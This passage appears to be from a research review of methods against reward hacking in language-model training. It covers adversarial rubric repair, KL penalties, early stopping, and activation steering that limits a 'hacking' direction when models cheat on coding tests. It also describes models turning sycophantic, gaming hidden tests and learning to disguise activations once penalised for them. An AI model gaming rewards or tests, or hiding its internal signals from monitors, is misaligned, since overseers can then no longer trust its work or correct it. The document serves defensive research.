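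The researchers tested how often the rubrics gave a higher score to the better of two responses when the better one was already known. Averaged over nine sets of comparisons, accuracy was 77.1 per cent, compared with 70.1 per cent for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0 per cent for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 72.8 per cent when the loop still wrote responses but no longer tried to exploit the rubric, which suggests that these attempts helped make the rubrics more accurate. The researchers report that policies trained with RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 settings.

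The loop makes at least six model calls per prompt in each round, so seven full rounds on the 12,519 medical prompts that Mahmoud and colleagues used would take more than half a million calls. Rules that apply to every prompt would take fewer calls to repair, because one revision could serve the whole training set.

The same language model wrote the attacks, checked the faults and made the repairs, so it could miss the same fault at every stage. A repair can also be too narrow, and no rubric can list every possible mistake. For example, a criterion about the location of Paris won't catch a false claim about its population.

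### Stopping early or staying close

Stopping training early and strengthening the KL penalty limit how far the policy moves from the starting model. In Beigi and colleagues' comparison, a KL penalty removed 41 per cent of the added sycophancy but lost 26 per cent of the helpfulness gain. On code, it removed 25 per cent of the added gaming but lost 42 per cent of the improvement on hidden tests. The penalty restrains good responses as well as exploits, and a very strong one can leave many of the starting model's violations in place.

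Early stopping can give a higher score than dropout if the developer finds the right moment to stop. In the ResearchQA experiment, stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, about 10 points above the late average with dropout. The two measures also work together, since the highest peak, 69.8, came from a run with dropout. Finding the peak required the stronger judge, which the researchers could afford to use only for periodic tests because it costs at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge. Cheaper signals of when to stop include the self-internalisation gap and the share of responses with unusual codes.

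Sun and colleagues usually got their best results after 100 to 200 steps, even though their runs went through all the prompts twice. But the best time to stop training can differ between principles, since exploits can appear at very different steps, as in Wang and colleagues' CHERRL runs. A developer who doesn't want to lose later improvement on everything else by stopping at the first exploit has to fix that exploit another way.

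### Steering the trained model

Representation engineering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) applied it to the open model Qwen3.5-27B on coding tasks from ImpossibleBench. A language model marked the passages in transcripts where Qwen decided to cheat or declined to. The average difference between the activations in the two kinds of passage gives a "hacking" direction, v.

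At each step of the model's reasoning, a program measures how far the activations h point in that direction, p = v · h, and caps the value at a threshold τ:

$$h\leftarrow h-\max(0,\;p-\tau)\,v$$

If τ is 3, the program subtracts 2 units of v when p is 5 and changes nothing when p is 2. Adding a fixed correction at every step would also alter reasoning unrelated to cheating.

Meek and colleagues compared steering against adding a written specification to the model's prompt that listed principles against reward hacking. They report that both reduced hacking, and that steering did so without a significant loss of ability. Steering directions found in coding tasks also worked against hacking in ordinary language. They predict that the specification will become less effective in long tasks, where software may shorten the earlier text and agents may receive conflicting instructions. A specification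 is much simpler to try than steering, and it doesn't require access to the model's activations.

They also combined the two approaches by steering the model towards the activations it had when its reasoning referred to the specification. The model's activations were already closer to these in passages where it declined to cheat than in passages where it cheated.

The behaviour may return if a developer turns steering off, because steering doesn't fix the reward or the policy's weights. Steering also requires examples of the exploit. Meek and colleagues use their measurements only after training, because penalising activations during training can teach a model to disguise them. R2M may have the same problem, since its reward depends partly on the policy's hidden states. The Auditor is less exposed because it uses the reward model's activations, which the policy can influence only through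 the text it writes.

### Principles of behaviour or quality of answers

Few of these measures have been tried in training with written principles of behaviour. Sparrow's repeated data collection and SALMON's added principles were, though SALMON's additions concerned habits such as self-praise more than serious harm. Meek and colleagues' specification is also a set of principles about conduct, but the model received it only after training.

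Beigi and colleagues studied sycophantic behaviour using a reward model trained on human preferences without written principles. Miao and colleagues also used preference data. Huang and colleagues tested R2M on general dialogue and summaries. Rubric Dropout's results come only from rubrics for medical and scientific answers.

One of the nine sets of comparisons in RubricArmor's test covered safety. On that set, its rubrics identified the better response 91.6 per cent of the time, compared with 89.9 per cent for rubrics written in one attempt. This gain was much smaller than the average over all nine sets. These figures measure the rubrics' accuracy on existing responses, not the behaviour of a policy trained to satisfy them.
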